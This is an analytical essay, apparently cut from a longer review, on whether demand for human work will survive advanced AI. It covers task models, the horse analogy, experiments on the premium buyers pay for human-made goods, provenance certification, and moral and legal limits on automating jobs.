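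Esposito and Zhang also model the speed of adoption. A sudden gain in AI's efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent at once. The same gain spread over seven years cuts them by only a quarter of a per cent, and hours recover after about seven years. In this model, people still have to review and correct what AI produces, so some paid work always remains. The model can help compare fast and slow transitions, but it can't show whether people would recover from broad automation.

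### New tasks and how long people keep them

All these moves required some work that people did better or more cheaply than machines. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo gave the standard account of them in 2018, though Restrepo's later AGI model drops this requirement. In the 2018 account, automation displaces people from existing tasks, while creating new tasks "reinstates" them, because people start with a comparative advantage in the new ones. Suppose an economy always has 100 tasks. If machines take over two human tasks a year, and two new human tasks replace two old automated ones, the number of human tasks stays the same. If machines take over three a year and there are still only two new ones, the number of human tasks falls by one a year.

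In the full model, the race between automation and new tasks partly corrects itself. When automation gets ahead, labour becomes cheaper, so inventors gain less from replacing people and more from devising new tasks for them. This result assumes that people are better suited to the new tasks, which Susskind rejects. He argues that machines are taking over more and more tasks and that there is no reason for new ones to be exempt. Spam filtering, for example, was a new task in the 1990s that software soon took over.

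A milder assumption is that machines can eventually learn every task, but people keep each new one for a while. The number of human tasks then settles at the number of new tasks per year times the years people keep each one. With two new tasks a year and 30 years each, people have 60 of the 100 tasks. If machines catch up after 5 years, people have 10. If AI also triples the number of new tasks to six a year, people have 30, which is half the original 60.

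People also need time to learn a new task. If training takes four years and machines master the task in two, nobody will ever earn a living from it. If AI learned unfamiliar tasks as quickly as people do, workers could therefore no longer stay ahead of automation by moving to new tasks, however many the economy created.

It would be most useful for a forecaster to know how long people have kept new tasks in the past, and whether that time is getting shorter. The census index can't show this because the Bureau does not systematically remove extinct titles, so there is no reliable record of when work ended. The index also lists only jobs that people hold, and Autor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure new tasks that go to machines. The 60 per cent figure therefore counts only new work that went to people.

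### Horses

The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief thought that the historical pattern of workers moving to new work would end. In a 1979 article, he used the replacement of horses by tractors to show that the usual measure of labour productivity is peculiar. The harvest per horse rises as horses disappear, but this does not mean that farmers need horses. By 1982 he was writing that past experience was no longer a reliable guide, because computers were taking over the functions of the nervous system as earlier machines had taken over those of muscle, according to a passage quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2016). He compared the future role of human workers with that of horses after tractors were introduced.

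The United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, by Albrecht's figures, but only about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms by 1960. Horses had kept their work through earlier mechanization because the new machines could not do everything a horse did. The telegraph replaced the Pony Express and railways replaced the stagecoach, but railways left short trips to horses, and cities in 1900 were full of horses pulling carriages and omnibuses. An observer at the time had good historical evidence that demand for horses would last, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee imagine one warning against a "lump of equine labor fallacy". The internal combustion engine could power both long and short trips, and there was little other work for horses to do.

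Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that people, unlike horses, can learn new and more complex tasks. That is a good explanation of why people did better than horses in the twentieth century. But this ability will protect people in the future only while they learn new tasks sooner than machines or do them more cheaply.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee agreed with Leontief that human labour might decline in importance, but they listed several differences between people and horses. In 2015 they expected people to keep their advantages in dexterity, common sense and new ideas for at least the next decade. In the decade since, AI has caught up with professionals on many office tasks, but robots still have more trouble with physical work. They considered their strongest reply to be that people want some services from other people, regardless of what machines can do.

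Brynjolfsson and McAfee also argue that people, unlike horses, own capital and can live on what it earns. They suggest a "robot dividend" modelled on Alaska's oil fund, which paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. Without such a scheme, ownership would do little for the poorest half of a population, which typically owns about 5 per cent of the wealth. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can vote and revolt. Voters might restrict job-destroying technologies, which would preserve some paid work, or redistribute income, which would make paid work less necessary. The vote is therefore a good reason to expect people to fare better than horses, but a weaker reason to expect them to have jobs.

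### Which parts carry over to a general technology

A technology that could do almost any work would still make products cheaper and raise average income, although the gains might go mostly to the owners of machines. Demand would still shift as people got richer, since the income effects that Comin and colleagues measured do not depend on what machines can do. Inventors would still create new products and services. Only the last step, in which the new spending pays for human labour, depended on machines being limited to certain kinds of work.

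In the economy of 100 workers, suppose machines can also do everything the 60 other workers do, at less than their current wage. Food still becomes cheaper, and people still spend the saving on something else, such as care or travel. But machines can provide those too, and when they do, the money goes to the machines' owners. The 15 former farmers and the other 60 workers will find or keep work only if they accept less than the machines cost, if buyers want a person, or if people believe the job requires one.

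Some evidence directly connects rising incomes with demand for human labour. In *What will be scarce*, Imas cites a study by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. But that study also comes from a period of partial automation. Rich households may buy tutoring because they want a human tutor, or because until recently only a human could tutor well. Imas argues that they are paying partly for the human element, but that is a separate claim about taste. He also thinks the transition would work best in rich countries, and worries about poorer countries that depend on making standardised goods for them.

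Albrecht argues that demand for human labour would disappear only if no money spent on any product reached a human worker at any point in its supply chain. He considers an economy in which AI has taken over 85 per cent of spending and the other 15 per cent goes to things like elder care, live performance and skilled trades, where labour makes up at least 30 per cent of the value. Workers would then receive at least 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5 per cent of all spending.

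Demand for workers could collapse without falling to zero, though, as demand for horses did. Millions of horses were left in 1960. If labour's share of value added fell from about 60 per cent to 4.5 per cent, it would drop by more than nine-tenths, slightly more than the number of horses did. As Albrecht says, a small share of a much bigger economy can still be a lot of money, but the economy would have to be 13 times its present size for workers to receive as much in total as they do now. The 15 per cent is also his own assumption, and the historical record can't confirm it, because buyers have rarely had to choose between a person and a machine that did the job better.

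## Demand for goods and services because a person made them

In the past, buyers could rarely choose between a person's work and a machine's that was at least as good. Researchers have recently begun to offer that choice in experiments, selling art prints, stories and computer games to people with real money to spend. The experiments measure how much buyers value *human provenance*, the fact that a person made or provided something, when it doesn't make the product better.

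### The relational sector

Alex Imas has done the most to turn this preference into a forecast. He is a behavioural economist at the University of Chicago and directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, so he works for a company that is trying to build the machines. Imas starts from the commodity, a product whose value to the buyer does not depend on who made it. Before industrialisation people knew the baker who made their bread, but hardly anyone today cares who assembled their phone. Machines can therefore replace the people who make commodities without buyers minding. The argument then runs as follows:

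1. AI makes commodities much cheaper, so real incomes rise.
2. People can only use so many commodities, but their wish for status, exclusive things and other people's attention has no obvious limit.
3. As they get richer, they spend a growing share of their income on satisfying that wish.
4. Machine-made versions satisfy it less well, because a person's involvement is part of what the buyer wants.
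5. Spending and jobs move to the *relational sector*, Imas's name for goods and services whose value partly lies in a person's involvement.

The first and third steps resemble the move from farms to services, and Imas relies on the income effects that Comin and colleagues measured. The fourth step is new in that the relational sector would employ people even where machines could do the work, because automation would spoil the product.

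The relational sector would include more than art and craft. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Imas gave the example of a doctor who leaves all paperwork and phone calls to machines. If patients will pay more for a person to deliver the diagnosis and support them, the doctor's job belongs to the relational sector, even if machines do most of its tasks.

Imas thinks that the labour share may well fall, but he forecasts that in rich countries the relational sector will take a growing share of spending and that labour will remain a substantial part of the economy.

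### Paying for what others cannot have

The second step rests on experiments about exclusivity. In *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) asked 118 people to write down the most they would pay for a T-shirt made for the researchers' laboratory. The experimenter then drew a price at random, and anyone who had written more than that price bought the shirt for it, so nobody could gain by misstating their limit. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one, two or three people from buying. The median offer was $2.50 when everyone could buy and $5 when some people could not.

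Excluding some people did not make the shirts scarcer for the rest. In a second experiment, 274 people took part in auctions for a single shirt. Randomly excluding some of them raised the average bid by 78 cents, a large increase when bids averaged $1.41. Excluding the people who wanted the shirt least had a much weaker effect. Bidders seem to have enjoyed owning something that a person who wanted it more could not have.

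These results support the idea that richer people will keep wanting exclusive things, but they don't connect that desire to human work. A short run of machine-made shirts or a house on a beach could satisfy it. Imas therefore needs evidence that people value exclusivity more when a person made the product.

That evidence comes from an experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. According to Imas, being the only copy instead of one of many added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print and 21 per cent to the value of an AI-made one. His account in the interview with Patel was slightly different. There he said that the price of the human-made print fell a lot when there were 500 copies, but that the number of copies made no difference for the AI print. In both versions, exclusivity mattered at least twice as much for human work. But if the 21 per cent figure is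 right, sellers of machine-made goods can also charge a premium for exclusivity, almost half as large as the one for human-made prints.

*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) reports another finding from Mandel and Imas, that even slight AI involvement sharply reduced the value of an artwork. If buyers generally react that way, the premium would go only to people who avoid AI altogether, and not to a translator who corrects machine drafts. But in experiments described by Columbia Business School, people rated art made by a person working with AI below human-made art and above art made by AI alone. The results may differ because Mandel and Imas asked participants for bids, while participants in the Columbia experiments, as described, gave judgements.

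### What people say and what they pay

Most people say they prefer human work when no money is at stake. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-made work. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies in which people rated the same paintings, music or headlines lower when told that a machine had made them. MIT Sloan, however, describes a study in which knowing the source raised people's opinion of human work without lowering their opinion of AI work.

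Few of these studies asked anyone to pay. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown, then gave it to 654 Americans. Half believed that Brown had written it, and half were told that ChatGPT had. Partway through the story, participants stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text, to read the ending.

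Readers who knew ChatGPT had written the story rated it clearly lower, especially for authenticity. But the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents, and the time they offered by less than 2 per cent. Although 37 per cent of readers said they would pay more for human writing, the label made almost no difference even to their offers. Readers may have been curious about the ending by then, and a label might matter more when someone is deciding whether to start a book. The decisions were also private, so readers could not display their principles to others by paying more.

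Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, built a small computer game market with 1,025 participants. Human designers started from a plain game, such as a version of Tetris, and sent three rounds of instructions to an AI that wrote the code. For other games, a language model wrote a single instruction and the same coding AI carried it out. Buyers stated what they would pay to play the new game instead of the plain one.

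In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for games designed by AI alone and 37 cents for games designed by people. Professionals such as game developers and graphic designers did better than amateurs but worse than the AI, and buyers rated the AI's games as more creative. The AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers did not know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

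That result is less precise than it looks. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a human label could have been worth as much as 7 cents, nearly a fifth of the average price of a human-designed game in the first study. But a premium that size would not have made buyers prefer the human-designed games, because they still offered more for the AI-designed ones when they knew the designer.

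The label was also odd because it described the designer as a participant who worked with an AI. Buyers who dislike any AI involvement would have had little reason to pay extra for that. A fairer test of Imas's idea would have included games that a person programmed alone. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that their results extend to star markets such as music, and suggest that buyers who knew the designer might behave differently.

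Some of the evidence on drawings also favours machines. *The Creativity of AI* found that participants rated AI-generated drawings as more creative than human ones and bid more for the AI-generated landscapes.

One way to reconcile these findings is that people pay more for human origin in things they own, such as a print, than in things they use up, such as a story or a minute of play. That would fit Imas's emphasis on exclusivity, but most household spending goes on things people use up. Another possibility is that people pay for human involvement when they want connection. Columbia Business School describes studies in which viewers felt less empathy for victims of hardship, such as survivors of natural disasters, when they believed AI had made the picture, and were sometimes less likely to donate.

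The donation results come closest to the market for care, but none of the experiments sold care. Someone who hires a carer may mainly want company, whereas a story or game is delivered entirely on a screen. The results for games and for art prints are equally weak evidence about demand for nurses.

### Chess, coffee and richer households

Chess is the usual example of a human activity that survived after machines became better at it. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov wondered whether sponsors would still pay for matches between people. He hoped that a person and a computer together would beat a computer alone, and for a while they did. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the best existing chess program in a hundred-game match without losing a game, and it is unclear whether a human partner now adds anything. Yet the *New York Times* reported at the end of 2022 that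 chess had not been so popular since the world championship of 1972.

Susskind says chess audiences enjoy watching people push against human limits, and that a machine's strength is irrelevant to that. They don't want the moves for their own sake, whereas people who buy a translated manual want the text, so better machines compete much more directly with translators than with grandmasters. Popularity also creates few jobs in chess, because a match with a million viewers still has two players.

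Susskind is more sceptical about empathy. Many professionals say that clients need personal contact, but people who once dealt with a friendly cashier or accountant now use automated checkouts and tax software, because they wanted the shopping or the tax return more than the conversation. He thinks automation still has a limit where people want someone to feel their emotions as well as recognise them, as a dying patient might.

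Starbucks is Imas's main business example. Making coffee is easy to mechanise, and the company spent years automating its cafés and running them with fewer workers. It then decided this was a mistake and began to hire more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with persuading customers to stay, though only the notes need a person. The extra baristas may also have shortened the queues, and the company's own explanation is weak evidence of what customers would pay for.

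Household spending covers much more of the economy. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Neither these figures nor Hubmer's finding about labour-intensive products shows whether buyers wanted a person to do the work or only wanted a good meal or a good school. Hubmer also found that other technological forces pushed the labour share down, so it has shrunk despite the taste for such products.

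### Why a small premium may support few jobs

Experimenters usually report the premium for human work as a percentage, but buyers have to cover a person's pay in dollars. Suppose a patient values an hour of machine interpreting at $10 and an hour with a human interpreter at $15. Her premium is 50 per cent, but that is only $5. The median American interpreter earns about $29 an hour, so she will use the machine if it costs almost nothing.

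The difference is easier to cover when many buyers share it. Translating a 100,000-word novel takes 40 days at 2,500 words a day, which costs about $9,200 at the median pay of about $230 a day. If the book sells 2,000 copies, a human translator adds about $4.60 to the cost of each, which enough readers might be willing to pay. If it sells 200, the translator adds about $46 to each.

The number of jobs also depends on how many customers each worker can serve. One translator can serve 2,000 readers, and one singer can serve millions, so even widespread demand for novels and songs made by people would support few jobs. Services that one person gives to another could support far more, but only if a single buyer values having a person do the work at nearly the worker's whole wage.

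Imas answers the objection that not everyone can be an artist by pointing out that a worker's involvement only has to make the buyer feel that the product was made for them. That opens the sector to people without rare talent, but it cannot employ unlimited numbers of them, because personal services take up the buyer's time as well as the worker's. If half the population worked 35 hours a week in one-to-one services, the average person, including children and the elderly, would have to receive 17.5 hours of them a week. That is plausible for small children or very ill people, but most adults would have to want much more tutoring, therapy and coaching than they buy now. Imas accepts that time is a constraint. Tailoring and furniture-making are exceptions, since customers need not be there while the work is done.

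Pay could also fall, because if people enjoy making things for others, many may do it for very little, which would increase the number of workers. More than 90% of the designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment would have paid something to keep the task instead of skipping it. On average they would have given up 41 cents, slightly more than the 37 cents their games later earned in the first study. Some of that reflects over-optimism about sales, because the designers expected to beat the AI.

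### Trammell's objection

Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, thinks that Imas underestimates how many new things machines will offer. On the podcast with Patel and Imas, Trammell imagined a Mongolian several centuries ago trying to forecast what people would buy in a richer world. People can use only so much yogurt and so many yurts and horses, so the forecaster might conclude that they would spend nearly all their money on singers. In fact, people invented other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. Trammell expects the same to happen again, although he says it could go either way.

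Imas's evidence from rich households is vulnerable to this objection because rich households today choose from the same goods as poor ones, while a richer society also has new goods. In a reply under Imas's essay, the writer, evidently Trammell, compares relying on this evidence to predicting how an American on $40,000 spends money by looking at someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income.

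Suppose a household with an income of 100 spends 10 on human services, and its income then rises to 1,000. It might spend 500 on human services if no new goods become available, but only 100, still a tenth of its income, if new machine-made goods are attractive enough.

Imas replied to Trammell in the essay that they are asking different questions. Imas wants to know which sectors will absorb spending and employment, while Trammell wants to know what happens to the labour share. The distinction is fair, but it makes the forecast less reassuring. If machines do everything else, the relational sector will employ everyone who works, even if it receives only a tenth of spending. In the example, workers as a group would still earn more than they do now if nearly all of the 100 went to them, but other people would be getting much richer from owning machines.

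Singers may also be a misleading example. Recordings let one singer entertain millions of people, so people could strongly prefer human singing and still spend only a tiny share of their money on it. In a related point, Imas says that performers are the wrong comparison and that doctors and teachers are a better one.

The history of computing partly supports Imas. Patel cites a finding by the economist Charles Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen even though the number of transistors has grown perhaps a trillionfold. When people's desire for more of a product falls faster than its price, they spend less on it and have more left for other things, including human work. But Patel adds that an advanced AI chip now costs more to rent than it did three years ago, because better models have created new uses for it.

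Demand for human work also depends on who holds the money. Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. Trammell argues that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save more, so their preferences will eventually dominate the economy. Imas answers that rich people have usually stopped accumulating because they died or gave money away, for example to build libraries, and that they will consume more once returns on investment fall. If machines do all the work that investment pays for, the rich would employ people only through their consumption.

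### Whether the taste will last

Susskind doubts that people will keep preferring a human process no matter how good the alternative becomes. He argues that they weigh this preference against the quality of the result, and that a large enough improvement in the result will outweigh it. A patient who prefers human doctors may change her mind when a machine catches cancers that doctors miss. Susskind also thinks people might come to love art because an AI made it, marvelling at a system that draws on the whole range of human experience.

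The experiments support the first of these doubts more than the second. In Conlon and Schwardmann's market, the AI designer had only one attempt and could not test its games, yet buyers preferred them whatever the label. Before seeing the AI's ideas, professional designers had predicted that their own games would sell for 17 cents more than the AI's. Creative workers' predictions may therefore be a poor guide to whether customers will stay loyal.

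Imas gave Patel an evolutionary reason to expect the preference to survive, though he did not present it as a prediction. He argued that people who want human company are more likely to find a partner and have children than people content with a simulation, so natural selection should preserve the preference. Even if this is right, tastes can change within one generation, while selection takes many.

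In Empiricrafting's *Alex Imas*, a podcast host asked Imas why anyone would need other people's admiration when AI characters could supply it endlessly. Imas replied that people are built to seek other humans' approval. The host conceded that this settles the matter "at least for one generation".

Tastes can also turn against machine-made goods. Abel and Johnson compare the present with the Arts and Crafts movement, a reaction against factory goods around 1900, and note that handmade products still sell for more than machine-made ones that work equally well. But the premium did not save most artisans' jobs. Imas attributes this to tight budgets, which made cheap machine-made goods the sensible choice for most households, and expects buyers to return to handmade ones as they get richer. So far this has happened only on a small scale, although incomes have risen enormously since factories arrived.

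### Faking and certifying human work

A seller can collect a premium for human work only if buyers believe a person made it. In late 2024 a blogger posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers which ones a person had made. Chen and colleagues analysed the answers of 11,123 people and found a median score of 60 per cent, when guessing would give 50. People who had chosen a picture as their favourite were 22 percentage points more likely than others to say that a person had made it.

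Even the respondents who most disliked AI art chose an AI-made favourite 47 per cent of the time. In every group, whatever its opinion of AI art, between a third and two fifths of respondents had an AI-made favourite that they believed a person had made. Their preference for human work was probably sincere, but they could not act on it without help identifying that work. Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers could not tell the difference either. They put the chance that a person had designed a game at about 59 per cent for the AI's games and 58 per cent for the human ones.

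Dishonest sellers can profit when buyers can't tell human work from machine work. If readers pay $5 more for a human translation, any publisher of machine translations can earn $5 more per copy by inventing a translator. The premium lasts only if it exceeds the cost of checking that a person did the translation.

PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage* reports that brands in clothing, baby products, cookware and beauty now advertise human-made content, and that Pinterest added controls for filtering out AI images after months of complaints. McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew an AI-made Christmas advertisement after a backlash. These examples show irritation with bad AI content, which may fade as the content improves. Some online booksellers now require labels on AI-generated books, but Abel and Johnson knew of no study of the effect on sales.

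Imas expects "provenance certifiers" to be one of the new occupations, and *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* argues for treating such checks as basic infrastructure for the labour market. The paper distinguishes work that is valuable for its origin, such as a painting, from work that is valuable because someone is present, such as in-person therapy. The buyer of a painting needs proof that a person made it, but a client can see that there is a therapist in the room. Remote work falls in between, because a patient who speaks to an interpreter by phone can no longer be sure that the interpreter is a person.

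A strict certificate would also be hard to earn. If bidders treat even slight AI involvement as spoiling the whole work, certifiers would have to check every stage, including research and first drafts. Most professionals would fail this test, and the few who passed would probably charge much more.

### Occupations and the missing figures

Imas names nurses, therapists, teachers, childcare workers, fitness instructors, personal chefs, tailors, craft brewers, live performers and spiritual guides as workers whose jobs are likely to survive automation. Education, care, hospitality, therapy and some other local services already employ nearly 50 million Americans, so Imas thinks the relational sector could be large. But that figure counts everyone in those fields, including hospital cleaners and payroll staff, whether or not customers care that a person does the work. Many teachers and nurses have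 jobs because no machine can yet replace them, and nobody knows how many of the 50 million workers would keep their jobs if machines could do the work.

To forecast how many people will still be paid to work in an occupation, a researcher would need to know how many buyers would pay the extra cost of a person, how much of the service each would buy, and how many buyers one worker can serve. For example, suppose a country uses a million hours of medical interpreting a year, machines can do it almost free, and a human interpreter costs $29 an hour. If a tenth of patients would pay that much for a person, they would buy 100,000 hours, enough for about 67 interpreters who each work 1,500 paid hours a year. If four tenths would pay, there would be work for about 270.

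The average premium people would pay for a human doesn't show how many would pay enough to hire one. Suppose a human interpreter costs between $5 and $50 more than a machine, and two groups of patients would each pay an average of $5 more for the human. If everyone in the first group would pay exactly $5 more, none of them hires an interpreter. If a tenth of the second group would pay $50 more and the rest nothing extra, that tenth does. Abel and Johnson compared the whole range of offers for their story and found no sign of a minority who would pay much more when it was labelled as human-written. But they were selling strangers a few minutes' reading, so the result may not hold for other goods and services.

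Imas told Patel that economists do not have such data and called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect it. He suggests asking people to choose between a service that machines provide entirely and a version that leaves a particular task to a person, and measuring what they would pay for the difference. Researchers would have to use real payments, because people's stated preferences have been a poor guide to their spending. They would also need to repeat the measurements as machines improve, since a patient who would pay $29 to avoid today's machine interpreter may not pay that much to avoid a better one.

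## Work reserved for people on moral or legal grounds

Moral convictions can protect more work than tastes do, provided people hold them firmly enough to turn them into rules. A patient who prefers a human interpreter keeps one in work only for as long as she is willing to pay extra. But if voters think every patient ought to have a human interpreter for a cancer diagnosis, they can make hospitals provide one, even for patients who would have been happy with a machine.

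### Wanting a person and thinking a person ought to do it

One way to tell a moral conviction from a taste is to ask whether someone minds what other people choose. A fan of human chess has no reason to care if her neighbour watches computers play. Someone who thinks only a person should sentence a criminal will object to a machine judge even in another country, and even if the defendant asked for one.

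Soldiering is a fairly pure case of work reserved for people on moral grounds. The person most affected by a decision to fire is the target, who isn't a customer, and opponents of autonomous weapons believe a human ought to make that decision. Care of the dying mixes moral grounds with the patient's own preferences. A dying man may simply want a nurse's company, while his daughter may think it wrong for a hospital to leave anyone to die with only a machine in the room.

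Catholic canon law lets only an ordained priest celebrate the Eucharist, so believers would not consider it celebrated if a robot performed the rite, however capable the robot was. A church can change its own rules, though, and the number of paid priests still depends on how many people attend and give money.

### Objections that better machines would answer

Susskind, who counts moral objections among his three limits to automation, asks which of these objections would survive as machines improve. Some people oppose machine sentencing because they expect it to be biased or impossible to explain, and that objection weakens as the results get better. Susskind also thinks the need for explanation is a poor reason to reserve work for people, because a doctor asked to explain a diagnosis soon falls back on instinct or experience, and a machine may one day explain its diagnosis more clearly. Other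 people object to a machine passing sentence at all, whatever the results, so improving the machine would not resolve their objection.

Philosophers have defended this second position in several ways. Some argue that only people are capable of moral judgement and that a machine could only imitate it. Others argue that only a person can answer for a decision. John Tasioulas also argues from solidarity that a judge and a defendant are both rational beings, and both can exercise their reason when one judges the other. A machine could reach the same verdict, or a better one, but it would not have that relationship with the defendant.

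The solidarity argument is most persuasive for serious crimes and much less so for parking fines. But if human judges wrongly convicted one innocent defendant in 50 and a machine one in 1,000, insisting on human judges would mean 190 more wrongful convictions among 10,000 innocent defendants. Many of those defendants would presumably choose the machine. Susskind expects cases like this to test even people who say that results don't matter to them.

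Solidarity with the defendant requires a judge who thinks about the case. A judge who signs a machine's recommendation without reading it shows the defendant no more solidarity than the machine would. The argument about responsibility would preserve fewer jobs, because one person can be responsible for thousands of decisions.

Susskind also describes aligning AGI with human values as a moral task that most researchers assume people ought to do. But the last step of OpenAI's 2022 plan for alignment research was to have AI systems do the research, which would leave people to set the aims and approve the results.

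### Which jobs Americans would forbid to AI

Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, tried to measure how much resistance to AI would remain if the technology improved. They asked 2,357 American adults about a sample of 940 occupations. Participants rated each occupation once with today's AI in mind and once imagining AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. They also rated how morally repugnant they found the use of AI in each occupation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

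The public supported automating 30 per cent of occupations with current AI, and 58 per cent with better and cheaper AI. Another 12 per cent, or about 113 occupations, stayed off-limits because people found automating them repugnant. For the remaining 30 per cent, people did not support automation even with much better AI, but they did not reject it outright.

| Most repugnant to automate | Score | Least repugnant to automate | Score |
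|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

The study collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. If answers typically differ from the average by two points, an average of 25 answers has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. The order within each column therefore means little, although the gap between clergy and file clerks is far too large to be due to chance. The scale probably reflects some tastes as well as moral convictions, since the athletes' placement is surprising when a race between robots wrongs nobody.

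Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* lists school psychologists and fraud examiners as jobs where AI is capable but people reject its use on moral grounds. But people would accept more automation of cashiers' and conveyor operators' work than machines can deliver. Friis and Riley found that the occupations people want to protect tend to pay more and to employ more white workers and more women. Childcare, one of the lowest-paid occupations in the country, is an exception on pay.

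These answers are all about an imaginary machine, and people often mispredict how they will behave once a real one is on sale, as the experiments with human-made stories showed. Later surveys suggest that people care most about who makes the final decision. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 online survey of 5,154 adults. Fewer than one in ten would let unsupervised AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure, and between 45 and 54 per cent wanted no AI in those decisions at all. But 34 per cent would let it assist with hiring and 26 per cent with parole. Respondents were judging AI as they know it, so some of their resistance may fade.

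Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a person. Of these, 81 per cent chose both, 14 per cent the person alone and 3 per cent the AI alone. The preference for both need not reflect a moral conviction, because a second reader might catch an error even if the first reader is better. In the same poll, 51 per cent opposed letting the military use AI to select targets and 36 per cent supported it.

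Opinion could also shift as generations replace one another, though it is hard to tell in which direction. In Boston University's *Survey* (2022), conducted before ChatGPT's release, adults under 35 were more than 30 percentage points more open than those over 54 to AI replacing trial judges and religious leaders. In the 2026 Quinnipiac poll, adults born since 1997 opposed AI target selection by 69 per cent to 24, while the oldest group supported it by 47 to 32.

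### What the law already reserves

Licensing is the oldest way the law reserves work for people. A state that lets only licensed doctors prescribe drugs excludes machines, even if its law never mentions them. But legislators wrote most such rules to keep out unqualified people, and that reason weakens if machines become reliable enough. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which Doctronic's AI system renews routine prescriptions, with doctors reviewing its early decisions.

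Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in 2025, bars AI from conducting therapy with clients and from making therapeutic decisions on its own, no matter how capable it becomes. A licensed professional must review any treatment plan that AI drafts. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation.

The Illinois law protects therapists from competition with products sold as therapy, but much less from other products that people use instead. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that is not presented as therapy, so someone who tells a general chatbot about a divorce may get much of what a therapist offers without anyone breaking the law. The law also allows therapists to use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, which could let each of them see more clients.

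Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires designers of systems for uses the Act classes as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and assistance to judges, to make sure that people can oversee the system, disregard its output and stop it. With a few exceptions, such as identifying people from biometric data, nobody has to approve each decision, so one person could oversee a great many. A non-binding recital adds that the final decision in court should remain with a human. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these uses until December 2027 at the latest.

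Bill Gates has proposed that governments deliberately keep some jobs off-limits to automation, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *‘Human reserved’* (2026). Writing about India in *‘Humans Only’* (2026), Sunny K S points out that it is hard to protect livelihoods while keeping essential services affordable. A rule that only people may teach does little harm where every child already has a teacher, but where many children have none, it could keep them from the only good teaching within their reach.

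### The mathematicians' claim

Mathematicians are the first profession to make a claim of this kind after machines had begun to solve its hardest problems. On 11 September 2026, in the week OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a joint declaration. They drafted it in about a week because they thought the matter too urgent for wider consultation (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). The medallists do not deny that AI can solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*). They also describe mathematics as a test case for other professions (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*).

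The medallists argue that a proof nobody understands does not achieve the purpose of mathematics. Their argument differs from the one about judges because they do not think it wrong for a machine to prove a theorem. If the aim is for people to understand, a machine cannot do that for them. But this does not show that anyone will pay people to understand mathematics. Universities and governments employ mathematicians partly for their results and partly for their teaching. If machines supplied both, mathematics might become like chess, which millions of people play but very few play for a living.

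Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the objections will seem less convincing over time. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that standards of understanding have always changed, and that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He expects that interpreting what an AI produces may take many mathematicians. That would provide work for people, at least until machines explain proofs better than people do.

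The earlier *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, reserves less for people. Its recommendations allow mathematicians to use AI if they disclose it, but give credit only to people and make human authors alone responsible for a paper's correctness. The recommendations are not binding. Reserving credit for people also does little to protect their work, because a paper could name only human authors even if a machine had found the whole proof.

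### A whole job or a signature

A figure such as 12 per cent of occupations is a poor guide to how many people would keep their jobs. The United States has roughly a million childcare workers and fewer than 50,000 judges and hearing officers, but each group counts as one occupation. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga rated tasks instead of occupations and found that statutes and professional standards keep far more work from AI than a requirement for human moral agency does. Most of the protection therefore comes from rules originally meant to ensure quality or safety.

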